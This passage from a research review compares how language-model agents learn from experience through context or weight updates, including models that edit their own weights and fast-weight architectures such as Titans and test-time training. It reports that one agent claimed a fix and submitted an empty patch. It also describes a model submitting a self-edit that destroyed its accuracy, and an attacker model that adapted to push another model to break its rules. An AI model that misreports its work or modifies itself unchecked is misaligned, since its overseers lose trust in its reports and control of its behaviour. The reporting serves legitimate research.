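The teacher decides only one step at a time because longer simulations gave worse results. Gou and colleagues also tried having a language model simulate the game. In one run, the model responded to the command "dance" with "You can't dance here" and then awarded ten points. The agent concluded that silly actions earned points and tried singing. In the game Detective, training on full simulated playthroughs kept 19% of the gain from context, compared with 68% for two-step simulations and 87% for single decisions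 without any simulation.

In SDPO and SDFT, the student writes the attempts and the teacher corrects them. When Gou and colleagues trained a student this way on two games, it kept only 9% and 0.4% of the gain. They suspect that a student without the record hardly ever reaches the situations where the record would help, so the teacher never gets to correct the decisions that matter. Training on what the student already tends to do probably protects SDFT against forgetting, but it may also stop a model from learning a strategy it would never try by itself. The two results come from different tasks and models, so a direct comparison is still missing.

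The distilled model improved mostly on the tasks it had practised. Its success rate rose by 46 percentage points on those tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 other software tasks. It improved as much in codebases it had never worked on (8.9%) as in familiar ones (8.8%). This suggests that it learned some general debugging habits, but little about how the familiar codebases were organised that would help with a new kind of task there.

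Gou and colleagues also repeated the whole process five times on six games, deleting the old records after each cycle. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts per game, so gains in the weights can accumulate. However, every cycle included all six games, so the model kept practising the old ones, much as it would with replay. None of the main experiments tests whether the distilled models lost unrelated abilities, such as translation or following safety instructions. The improvement on new software tasks rules out only a general collapse in programming ability.

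Unlike notes, training also requires a large amount of generated text. In the largest run, the teacher wrote 2.8 times as much text as the experience contained. With a sixteenth as many training sequences, the model retained 32% of the gain instead of 65%.

### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, two groups reported a different way to change weights, in which a language model examines a network's weights and rewrites some of them by its own reasoning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. Astra could run code and test the small model but could not train it.

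According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra had practice problems and could run the small model for at most 50 rounds. It found that two of the model's layers wrote a signal that kept the model repeating itself, and it weakened the signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
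| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Before the edit, the small model repeated the same lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so it finished only about 7% of its answers. After the edit it finished 67%. Finishing more answers is enough to account for the higher scores without any new mathematical ability, and it would also explain why instruction following improved. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the model had not been bad at mathematics in the first place. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck this way, Astra's best edit raised MATH-500 only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing can remove an obstacle to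 an ability but may not be able to add a missing ability.

It is also unclear how much of the repair needed a frontier model. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), Nathan Barry did the same job in a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. He used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) praises the group for releasing its complete logs, but notes that some of the group's eight experiments rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned the skill by reading about similar experiments by human researchers.

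Astra was editing another model, thousands of times smaller than itself. Two weeks later, the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model had improved itself. In each session, the model received its weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could run up to 200 pieces of code and test itself up to 20 times. The software blocked any attempt to compute gradients.

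One tool available to it weakens a chosen signal. If *u* is a direction in the network's internal signals, with length 1, and *W* is the matrix that writes to them, the edit is

*W* → *W* − *α* *uu*ᵀ*W*.

With *u* = (1, 0) and *α* = 0.05, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4), because the edit shrinks the part along *u* by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. In an early session, the model compared its internal signals on answers it finished with those on answers it didn't, and used the difference as *u*. It first edited a late layer, where the difference was large, but this made its test results worse. It then edited layer 8 instead, and its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

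Fan and colleagues then had each edit checked on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the next eight sessions. The best edit from the other three sessions raised the model's accuracy to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers to each. That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, which makes the memory inside those layers fade faster. Again, the main visible effect was that the model finished more answers before the length limit.

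The gain of 6.6 points is far too large to be luck, but it is the best result from eight sessions. A second edit gained 4.0 points, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports a gain of 0.5 points for the third. If each withdrawal is counted as zero, the average gain per session was about 1.4 points.

Fan and colleagues also say that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The three edits were submitted in ascending order of accuracy, which would happen by chance one time in six if they were unrelated. If the last two had been submitted in the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful change to itself, but not whether it could build a second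 improvement on the first.

A separate test shows more clearly that the model can diagnose a fault. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The researchers told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix because one weight there was 1,397 times the typical size, and it reduced the extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also restored most of the copy's performance on image problems, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

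The smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their own weights until they could no longer solve anything, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted its edit anyway, taking its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the comparison includes very few sessions of each size. When the 27-billion-weight model worked under the same token limit as the others, it also ended without an improvement, though it withdrew its edit. Its first successful session used a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

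### Many updates and unreliable feedback

A deployed agent might update itself every night for years. The experiments above stop after a handful of updates, or restart from the original weights each time. Small losses that are hard to detect after one update could add up. If each update removed 1% of the model's remaining performance on an old task, the model would lose 63% of its original performance on that task after a hundred updates. The true loss might be smaller or might level off, but no result so far shows which. Such losses are also hard to test for, because an operator can't check every ability of a general-purpose model.

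We also don't know how the methods behave in the strongest models. SEAL's largest model had 7 billion weights, Fan and colleagues' had 27 billion, and Gou and colleagues used unnamed in-house ByteDance models. Outside researchers can't train the weights of Claude or GPT-6 Astra because the companies keep them private. Larger models might forget less because they have more room for new knowledge, and their better in-context learning should make them better teachers in self-distillation. But they would be more expensive to update and recheck.

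The other untested condition is unreliable feedback. The experiments used exam answers, game scores and software tests, which are nearly always right, whereas customers sometimes approve wrong answers. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hard task once in 100 attempts, and customers wrongly approve 5% of its failures. Among 1,000 attempts there would be 10 real successes and about 50 false ones, so about five out of six rewards would go to mistakes. If customers approved one attempt in a group of four failures, GRPO would give that attempt a credit of +0.75. Random errors would partly cancel out over many attempts, but a consistent error, such as customers preferring confident answers, would push the weights in the same direction every time. An operator can't delete a false lesson from the weights the way they can delete a false note, and going back to an earlier copy of the model also discards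 everything useful it has learned since.

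## Context and weight updates compared

Gou and colleagues found that experience helped an agent more when it was kept in the agent's context than when it was trained into the weights, but the agent was repeating tasks it had already tried. An operator choosing between the two methods needs to know which helps more on the next task. This can't be answered by comparing separate papers, because they use different models, tasks and feedback. A few recent studies tested both methods with the same model and tasks, but their results conflict.

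### One agent in four environments

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, made the most direct comparison so far. Working at Apple, they tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks from existing benchmarks:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library for handling data;
- 21 jobs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, mostly to do with files;
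- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in ScienceWorld's simulated laboratory;
- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database.

On each task, the agent makes 16 attempts in separate copies of the environment, and its score is the share that succeed. It learns from the results only after all 16 attempts. It also tries the same task again to gain more experience, but these later attempts don't count toward the score. The score therefore reflects only what the agent learned from earlier tasks. Every method works through each series of tasks in the same five random orders.

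For in-context learning, the software replayed past attempts and their results, using up to 75,776 tokens. Four policies differed in whether they kept failed attempts and whether they dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones at the token limit. For weight updates, GRPO or SDPO trained a LoRA adapter that carried over from task to task. The table shows average success rates. The rows with context use the best policy overall, which kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts at the limit.

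| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

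Context alone gained 20.6 points, GRPO alone gained 8.2, and the two together gained 22.8. The separate gains add up to 28.8, so much of GRPO's benefit seems to overlap with that of context.

The extra 2.2 points from adding GRPO to the best context policy could be due to chance. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.3 points, and GRPO improved only 13 or 14 of the 20 runs (four environments in five orders). A fair coin lands heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13% of the time. The results for the other policies are stronger evidence that GRPO helps, because it raised the average under all four. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came under the policy that kept failed attempts and stopped adding to the context once it was full. GRPO improved all 20 runs under that policy.

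The choice of what to keep also made a large difference. On the app tasks, policies that kept failures reached 63–67%, compared with about 78% for those that kept only successes. On the code tasks, where the agent seldom succeeded, the best result with frozen weights (39.4%) came from a policy that kept failures.

### Fewer searches and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues examined the agents' actions to explain these scores. With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less effort rediscovering its environment. It searched the code and looked around the laboratory less, and it almost stopped opening the apps' documentation. Even its successful attempts took fewer turns. With GRPO alone, the agent explored nearly as much as the frozen agent but succeeded more often.

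But the agent with context also skipped steps that it still needed. The procedure for requesting a payment is the same for every bill, but the amount changes. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. In one attempt with context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted immediately. It may have copied the amount from an earlier task, since $31.25 is a quarter of $125. In an attempt with both context and GRPO, the agent calculated 119 ÷ 4 and checked its three requests before submitting.

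All 16 attempts with context and GRPO succeeded on this task, compared with 10 with context alone. However, the model read the data back after its last change in only seven of those 16 attempts.

GRPO can restore useful checks because it compares attempts that had the same context. Suppose the agent tests its answer first in eight of 16 attempts and succeeds in six of them, but submits immediately in the other eight and succeeds in only two. The mean reward is 0.5. The attempts with a test get an average credit of 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and the others get −0.25, so the update makes testing more likely. The agent can't tell from a single replayed success whether the check mattered.

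Agents with context and GRPO still explored less than the frozen agent, but they checked their work more often than agents with context alone. On code tasks, they more often ran the same test before and after an edit. In melting-point experiments, they more often inspected what they were heating.

SDPO didn't reliably have this effect. Its teacher has already seen a successful attempt or feedback, so the teacher is less likely to look things up. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that the student may then learn to skip the search even though it doesn't have the answer. In one attempt at a code task, the agent with both context and SDPO claimed to have fixed a different bug and submitted an empty patch.

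### The database tasks

GRPO alone scored slightly higher than the best context policy on the database tasks (33.1% against 32.7%), but the difference is well within the margin of error. The two policies that kept failed attempts did not improve on the frozen agent's 28.5%.

The agent could query the database to test a repair before submitting it. With context alone, it did so less often as the series went on. With GRPO added, querying declined at first, then recovered towards the frozen agent's level. Under the policy that gained most from GRPO, wrong submissions fell substantially and successes rose. Unfinished attempts also rose, probably because the agent had only five turns and each query used one.

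Querying didn't always help. On the last task of one series, the agent with context alone submitted without querying in all 16 attempts and failed every time. The frozen agent and the agent with GRPO alone queried first in every attempt but also failed every time, because the grader required a row order that the task hadn't specified. On another task, the agent with context and GRPO always queried and succeeded twice, while the agent with context and SDPO never queried and succeeded six times. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the restored checks caused the higher scores. They suggest testing this by requiring or preventing the checks.

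The length of the series may also have helped GRPO. GRPO made eight training steps per task, or 352 over the 44 database tasks, about twice as many as in any other environment. When the software kept failures and dropped the oldest attempts, the context had room at the end for attempts at only about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because on the code tasks the same policy had room for only about six of the 21 earlier tasks and still beat GRPO by a wide margin.

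### New subjects, changed facts and weak signals

The environments in the Apple experiments stayed the same throughout. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested what happens when the subject or the facts change. They ran eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, ACE and GEPA, left the weights unchanged and carried text forward. GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reviewing the model's mistakes. The weight-update methods included ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT and GRPO.

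A test of learning new subjects gave the model 500 examples of tool use, then 500 finance questions and then 500 biology questions. GEPA quickly raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

These results may overstate how much the prompt methods forget. Each subject required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could therefore lower the finance score without any loss of finance knowledge. Each stage of the experiment also continued from the previous stage's prompt, whereas an operator could keep a separate prompt for each subject.

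Harrington and colleagues tested changed facts, taken from Wikipedia edits made between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA improved most on changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done well across subjects, fell further on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the weight-update methods that avoided this damage, GRPO adapted best, but its average improvement on changed facts was only 1.6 points, equivalent to less than one of the 50 test facts.

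The data may have caused much of the apparent damage. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a name or reorder a list. When Harrington and colleagues filtered out such edits and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. GRPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts while its score on unchanged facts held steady. Their version of SDPO also reached 0.22, up from 0.17 before training. This version trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones, so its results are not comparable with those for SDPO in the Apple experiments. Each stage of training had only about 16 update steps, which may have been too few to learn 500 facts.

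The third test had a weak and noisy signal. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. It started at about 50% accuracy and trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. GRPO and both prompt methods did badly on future years, while SDFT's accuracy on them rose to about 62%. GRPO is vulnerable here because it rewards lucky guesses as much as sound predictions. But SDFT reached 62% late in the series, when few future years were left to test, and each year had only 50 test reports, so luck may explain part of the result.

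A fourth test used chains of linked tasks in web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised the success of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40.0%. Both methods can evidently help with such work, but the results can't be compared directly because the models were different.

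Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This is compatible with the Apple results, because neither GEPA nor ACE keeps full past examples in the context. Both have to condense them into general instructions or a playbook, which is a poor way to store hundreds of unrelated facts.

### Facts and habits

Weight updates do badly with facts partly because a model often learns them in too narrow a form. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning. Some of the sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them. After fine-tuning on these, the model scored close to zero at choosing the right name for a description from four options, where guessing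 would have scored 25%. It always chose names that had come after a description in its training data. With the same sentences in its context, it answered almost perfectly.

Context had a smaller advantage when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names, so that the model could often reach a conclusion in more than one way. In-context learning was still better overall, but it hardly helped when the model knew only a category's parent and had to infer all its other properties.

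Fine-tuning often did better than in-context learning once a model had expanded the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences with the original information in its context, then added these to the training data. As with SEAL, extra computation before the update made the new knowledge more flexible. However, the model received all the facts in advance and didn't have to discover any by trial and error.

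*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates were clearly better at a different kind of task. Qwen3-8B had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B encountered each of 100 scenarios only once, which rules out GRPO. The CLaaS system instead stores each attempt and uses it in several updates to a LoRA adapter.

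| Method | Success on later, unseen scenarios | Success on all scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The last column includes scenarios the model had already trained on, so the results on unseen scenarios are better evidence of learning. Examples in context hardly helped on the unseen scenarios, perhaps because the attacker changed its methods and past examples soon went out of date. A stronger habit of following the rules would still work, because that remained the right response.

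The difference between facts and habits may also explain why SDPO worked well here and badly in the Apple experiments. In Fallah and colleagues' task, the rules were already in the prompt, so the model had nothing to look up and couldn't learn to skip a necessary search. But they tested only that task, and haven't shown that weight updates would also do better for learning how an unfamiliar database works.

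### Training prompts and weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, ICML 2026) alternates between improving a model's prompts and training its weights. GEPA first searches for several good prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps with those prompts in place, and GEPA searches again using the updated model. The prompts can hold details specific to the task, so the weights should need to change less.

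They compared it with reinforcement learning alone on predicting the output of programs, on mathematics and on checking facts across several documents. On programs and fact-checking, the combination matched the best result of reinforcement learning in a third of the training steps. In mathematics, reinforcement learning needed 1.4 times as many steps. Fitted curves also suggest that the combination would end up with higher accuracy:

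| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | With prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Fact-checking | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The difference was larger when the task changed. In one run, the model trained on fact-checking for 200 steps, then on program output, then on physics. Accuracy on program output rose from 18.5% to only 21.1% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached 39.8% with the combined method. In another test, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them fact-checking. The model first trained with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, a severe loss of plasticity. The model first trained with the combined method learned fact-checking almost as well as one with no earlier training.

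These models trained on large sets of graded exercises, whereas a deployed agent has to learn from whatever work it receives. Counting training steps also understates how much computation the combined method needs, because the prompt search requires its own attempts and a second model to criticise them.

A weight update trained alongside stored attempts may come to depend on them. Mirtaheri and colleagues took agents that had learned through both context and GRPO and removed either the adapter or the stored attempts. With both, one agent solved 43.8% of the code tasks it had already seen. It solved 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the stored attempts. On the app tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. An operator who clears such an agent's memory can't assume that the agent will keep what it learned, or even perform as well as the original model.

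### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what the experience could teach, in the feedback and in the amount of experience.

| Study | What the model had to learn | Feedback | Amount of experience | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | invented facts and what follows from them | none; facts supplied | up to 3,600 examples | context, unless the training data included inferences |
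| Mirtaheri and colleagues | how code, apps and a database work | reliable grades for 32 or more attempts per task | 21–44 tasks | context, slightly better with GRPO |
| Fallah and colleagues | resisting a changing attacker | verdicts and text on one attempt per scenario | 100 scenarios | weight updates |
| Tiwari and colleagues | reasoning skills | grades for repeated attempts | hundreds of training steps | both together |

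The kind of knowledge being learned best explains the pattern. An agent can use a fact as soon as it is in the context, while a habit may take many examples to change. The Apple experiments fit this explanation, since context mainly saved the agent from relearning its environment, and GRPO changed how often it checked its work. But this is an interpretation after the fact, and none of these experiments compared facts with habits while keeping the feedback and the amount of experience the same.

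The available feedback also matters. GRPO in the Apple experiments had 32 graded attempts at every task, but a company can't send 32 versions of an email to the same customer to see which one works. The CLaaS results show that weight updates can work with one attempt per scenario, though an automatic checker still judged each attempt.

Weight updates may help more on longer series, but the evidence is weak. Mirtaheri and colleagues also ran longer series of 32 tasks from another code library and 64 from another database. Adding GRPO to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points on these, compared with 4.2 and 3.6 points on the shorter series of the same kinds. They used only one task order for the longer series, so the difference could easily be chance.

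Most of these experiments used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, and the results could differ for much stronger models. Tablan and colleagues found that notes with corrections let Claude Sonnet 5 solve 28 of the 57 banking requests it had never solved without memory, but they didn't test weight updates. The Apple comparison used only one adapter size and one learning rate, so other settings might have improved the weight-update results.

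The methods also used unequal resources. In the Apple experiments, SDPO received 48 attempts per task and three training steps, while GRPO received 32 attempts and eight steps. In-context learning needed no training, but the model had to process up to 75,776 extra tokens for each attempt. Harrington and colleagues report up to an hour on eight H100 processors for each stage of training, while their prompt methods ran through paid online services. For an agent that handles a few requests a day, replaying past attempts may well take less compute than training. With thousands of similar requests, the compute for an update is spread over many uses, while replaying means processing the same history again for every request unless the software can reuse its cache.

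## Architectures that learn while they run

Replaying past attempts takes more computation as they accumulate, and training an adapter is a separate job that someone has to schedule and check. A third approach builds the learning step into the network, so that the network changes part of itself as it processes input.

These architectures have a fixed-size memory made of fast weights, which the network rewrites as input arrives. The remaining weights, sometimes called slow weights, control what goes into the memory and stay fixed after training. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trace fast weights back to the 1980s and credit a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber as a major inspiration for today's versions.

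### Correcting a memory instead of adding to it

Fast weights often store pairs of keys and values, as the key-value cache does, but in a single matrix instead of a growing list. If the matrix is *M*, the memory returns *Mk* for the key *k*. The simplest way to store a value *v* is to add it:

*M* → *M* + *vk*ᵀ.

Suppose a shop gives customers two weeks to return a product and later extends the period to five. The memory stores 2 under some key, then 5 under the same key. If the key is the number 1, *M* goes from 0 to 2 and then to 7. Looking up the key now gives seven weeks instead of five.

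The delta rule, an old learning rule by Widrow and Hoff, first looks up what the memory already returns for the key and then adds only the error:

*M* → *M* + *η*(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ,

where *η* is the step size. With a step size of 1, the first error is 2 − 0 = 2, so *M* becomes 2. The second error is 5 − 2 = 3, so *M* becomes 5, which is the current policy.

This is one step of gradient descent on the memory's squared error, ½‖*Mk* − *v*‖². Tandon and colleagues note that simple addition is also gradient descent, but with every error computed using the memory's starting weights. The simplified attention layer in the theory section added old and new outputs for the same reason.

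The delta rule can still damage other memories. If two keys overlap, correcting the value stored under one also changes what the memory returns for the other, just as a gradient step on the small linear model spoiled an older prediction. The rule may also leave an outdated value in place if the new one arrives under a different key, such as when the text words the returns policy differently.

DeltaNet is a network design that uses the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, which shrinks the whole memory to make room for new material. The network computes the shrinking factor from each token.

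### Test-time-training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the matrix with a small model that trains while the network reads. Their test-time-training layer takes the place of an attention layer. Its fast weights *W* belong to an inner model *f*, which is linear in one version and a two-layer network in the other. For each token, the slow weights produce a key, a value and a query. The layer takes a gradient step to reduce

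‖*f*(key; *W*) − value‖²,

and then outputs *f*(query; *W*).

Pre-training determines what the layer's keys and values represent. It adjusts the slow weights so that the inner model, after its updates, helps to predict the next token. The optimiser therefore needs to compute how a change in the slow weights would alter the inner model's gradient steps, which means taking gradients of gradients.

Updating after every token is slow because each step must wait for the one before. The layer therefore processes 16 tokens at a time and computes all their errors using the weights from the end of the previous group. This partly brings back the problem with simple addition. If both return periods appeared in one group, a linear memory with a step size of 1 would again give 7. Sun and colleagues found that the model predicted text better with smaller groups but took longer to run.

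Sun and colleagues tested networks with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. With up to 32,000 tokens of context, both versions kept predicting better as they read more, as a transformer does. Mamba, a popular network with a simpler fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. In both versions, the number of calculations per token stays constant however long the text is, but the two-layer version lost a lot of time moving its fast weights in and out of the processor. They left open whether the benefits of such layers would outweigh the time they take.

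### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave the inner memory momentum and a forget gate. The memory *M*, again a small network, changes with each token in two steps:

*S* → *ηS* − *θ*∇ℓ,

*M* → (1 − *α*)*M* + *S*.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the memory's error on the current token, which is large when the token is surprising. *S* carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so an unexpected event also affects what the memory stores from the next few tokens. *α* is the forget gate. If it stays at 0.1 and nothing renews a stored value of 5, the value falls to 4.5 after one token and about 1.7 after ten. The network recomputes *η*, *θ* and *α* for every token, so it can keep *α* near zero during a relevant passage and raise it when the subject changes.

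The memory works alongside ordinary attention. The version that handled long inputs best divides the text into segments. For each segment, it retrieves related material from the memory, places it before the segment and applies attention to both. It then updates the memory with the result.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, this version averaged 52.5% on eight language tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 49.6% for Gated DeltaNet. The difference was much larger on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model must find one item in a long irrelevant text. On the hardest of these, with 16,000 tokens, this version scored 95.2%, while DeltaNet, Mamba 2 and test-time-training layers scored zero. Removing the forget gate lowered the memory module's accuracy on long inputs from 92.7% to 85.6%. The module trained slightly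 more slowly than Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, and making it deeper slowed training further.

The Google blog post *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Titans as updating its core memory while it runs. But the needle tests show only that the memory works within one long input. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, came closer to testing whether the memory can learn over a longer period. They had to rebuild Titans from the paper's description because Google had not released the code. After training a small version on 30% of a collection of news articles, they froze everything except the memory, which continued to train.

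After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training it slowly got worse. Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that the frozen layers, which supply the memory's keys and values, no longer suited the memory as it changed. The memory did help within an article, since removing it reduced accuracy at filling in hidden words from 5.5% to 5.2%. These scores are low because the model was very weak and read only 32 tokens at a time, so a large Titans model might do better. Still, a memory can evidently help within a document without accumulating anything useful across documents.

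### End-to-end test-time training

Titans and the earlier layers train their memories to match values to keys, which is only indirectly related to predicting text. Tandon and colleagues dropped the keys and values and trained the fast weights directly on next-token prediction.

Their model is close to an ordinary transformer, except that its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model measures how well it predicted them and takes a gradient step that changes only the feed-forward layers (the small networks that follow attention) in the last quarter of the model. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

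Dynamic evaluation, an older method that trains a language model on the text it is reading, tends to help less than Tandon and colleagues' method because pre-training hasn't prepared the model for such updates. Their method lets the model update itself on every training text as it would in use, then adjusts its starting weights to reduce the errors it makes along the way. In a toy model without attention, updates barely improved predictions without this preparation, but with it the model did almost as well as one with full attention. Switching on such updates in an existing model would therefore probably achieve little. Tandon and colleagues think developers could start from an existing transformer and add the preparation afterwards, but they haven't tried it.

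The models had 125 million to 3 billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, the largest predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size with full attention and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the text grew longer. But training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and most pre-training uses short texts.

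Some of the advantage over full attention appears within the first 1,000 tokens, before the first update, so it does not come from learning from the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in predicting the text just ahead, since later updates will adapt them to whatever follows. The updates also matter, because without them the model, with the same 8,000-token window, performed worst of all those compared at 128,000 tokens.

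The updated weights are much worse at keeping exact details. In one test, each 3-billion-weight model had to find a pass key hidden in a long text. The last column is a simple calculation of how much of the text fits in the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | End-to-end test-time training | Share of text in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
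| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6.25% |

The model found the key about as often as the key would fall within the window by chance, so the fast weights seem to have retained almost no keys. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a drawback of compression, which discards details that look irrelevant. A pass key is deliberately unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas a name that keeps recurring might be retained. But an agent that needs the exact name of a database table it saw 50,000 tokens ago would still be safer if it had written the name down.

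A key-value memory similar to Titans did no better in the same test, finding 43% of the keys at 16,000 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in *Titans*. The forget gate, the training or how the memory connects to attention may explain the difference, but neither paper tests the two designs side by side.

### Nested Learning and Hope

A transformer's memory updates at only two speeds. Attention takes in every new token but loses it when the context ends, while the feed-forward layers keep what they learned in training and never change afterwards. *Nested Learning* treats a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own stream of information, and proposes adding levels that update at speeds between these two.

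Its model, Hope, combines a sequence model that modifies itself with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The faster block can follow the current task, and the slower one is less likely to lose older material because it changes a tenth as often. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the design to images, calls the update rule Delta Gradient Descent. It also limits the step size to keep the memory stable, which makes sense because the network's updates affect its later updates.

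In Google's announcement of the approach, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) presented it as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Seven months later, in *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) wrote more cautiously that Hope can postpone forgetting, but that this is not enough for robust continual learning. New knowledge still shares the model's existing capacity with old knowledge, and Hope tends to strengthen only the memories that the current context calls up.

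### The sleep framework

In October, Google Research (2026) presented a "sleep framework" on its blog as a new way for language models to retain knowledge. The model stops reading from time to time and reorganises what it has learned.

Sleep has two stages. The first, consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast block to the next slower one before the fast block changes:

1. The software computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
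2. It sets up a student copy of the model that has these new weights in the fast block and a small set of extra weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, in the slower block.
3. The model in its old state acts as the teacher. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions on text that the two models generate, and only the extra weights change.
4. The software applies the fast block's update, keeps the extra weights in the slower block, and clears any that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.

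This resembles the self-distillation methods described earlier, except that the teacher's advantage is the memory it is about to lose. A student trained only to match the teacher's predictions could store the knowledge but was poor at using it. Behrouz and colleagues therefore also have the student complete passages written by the teacher, and reward completions that are similar to the teacher's text in meaning and wording.

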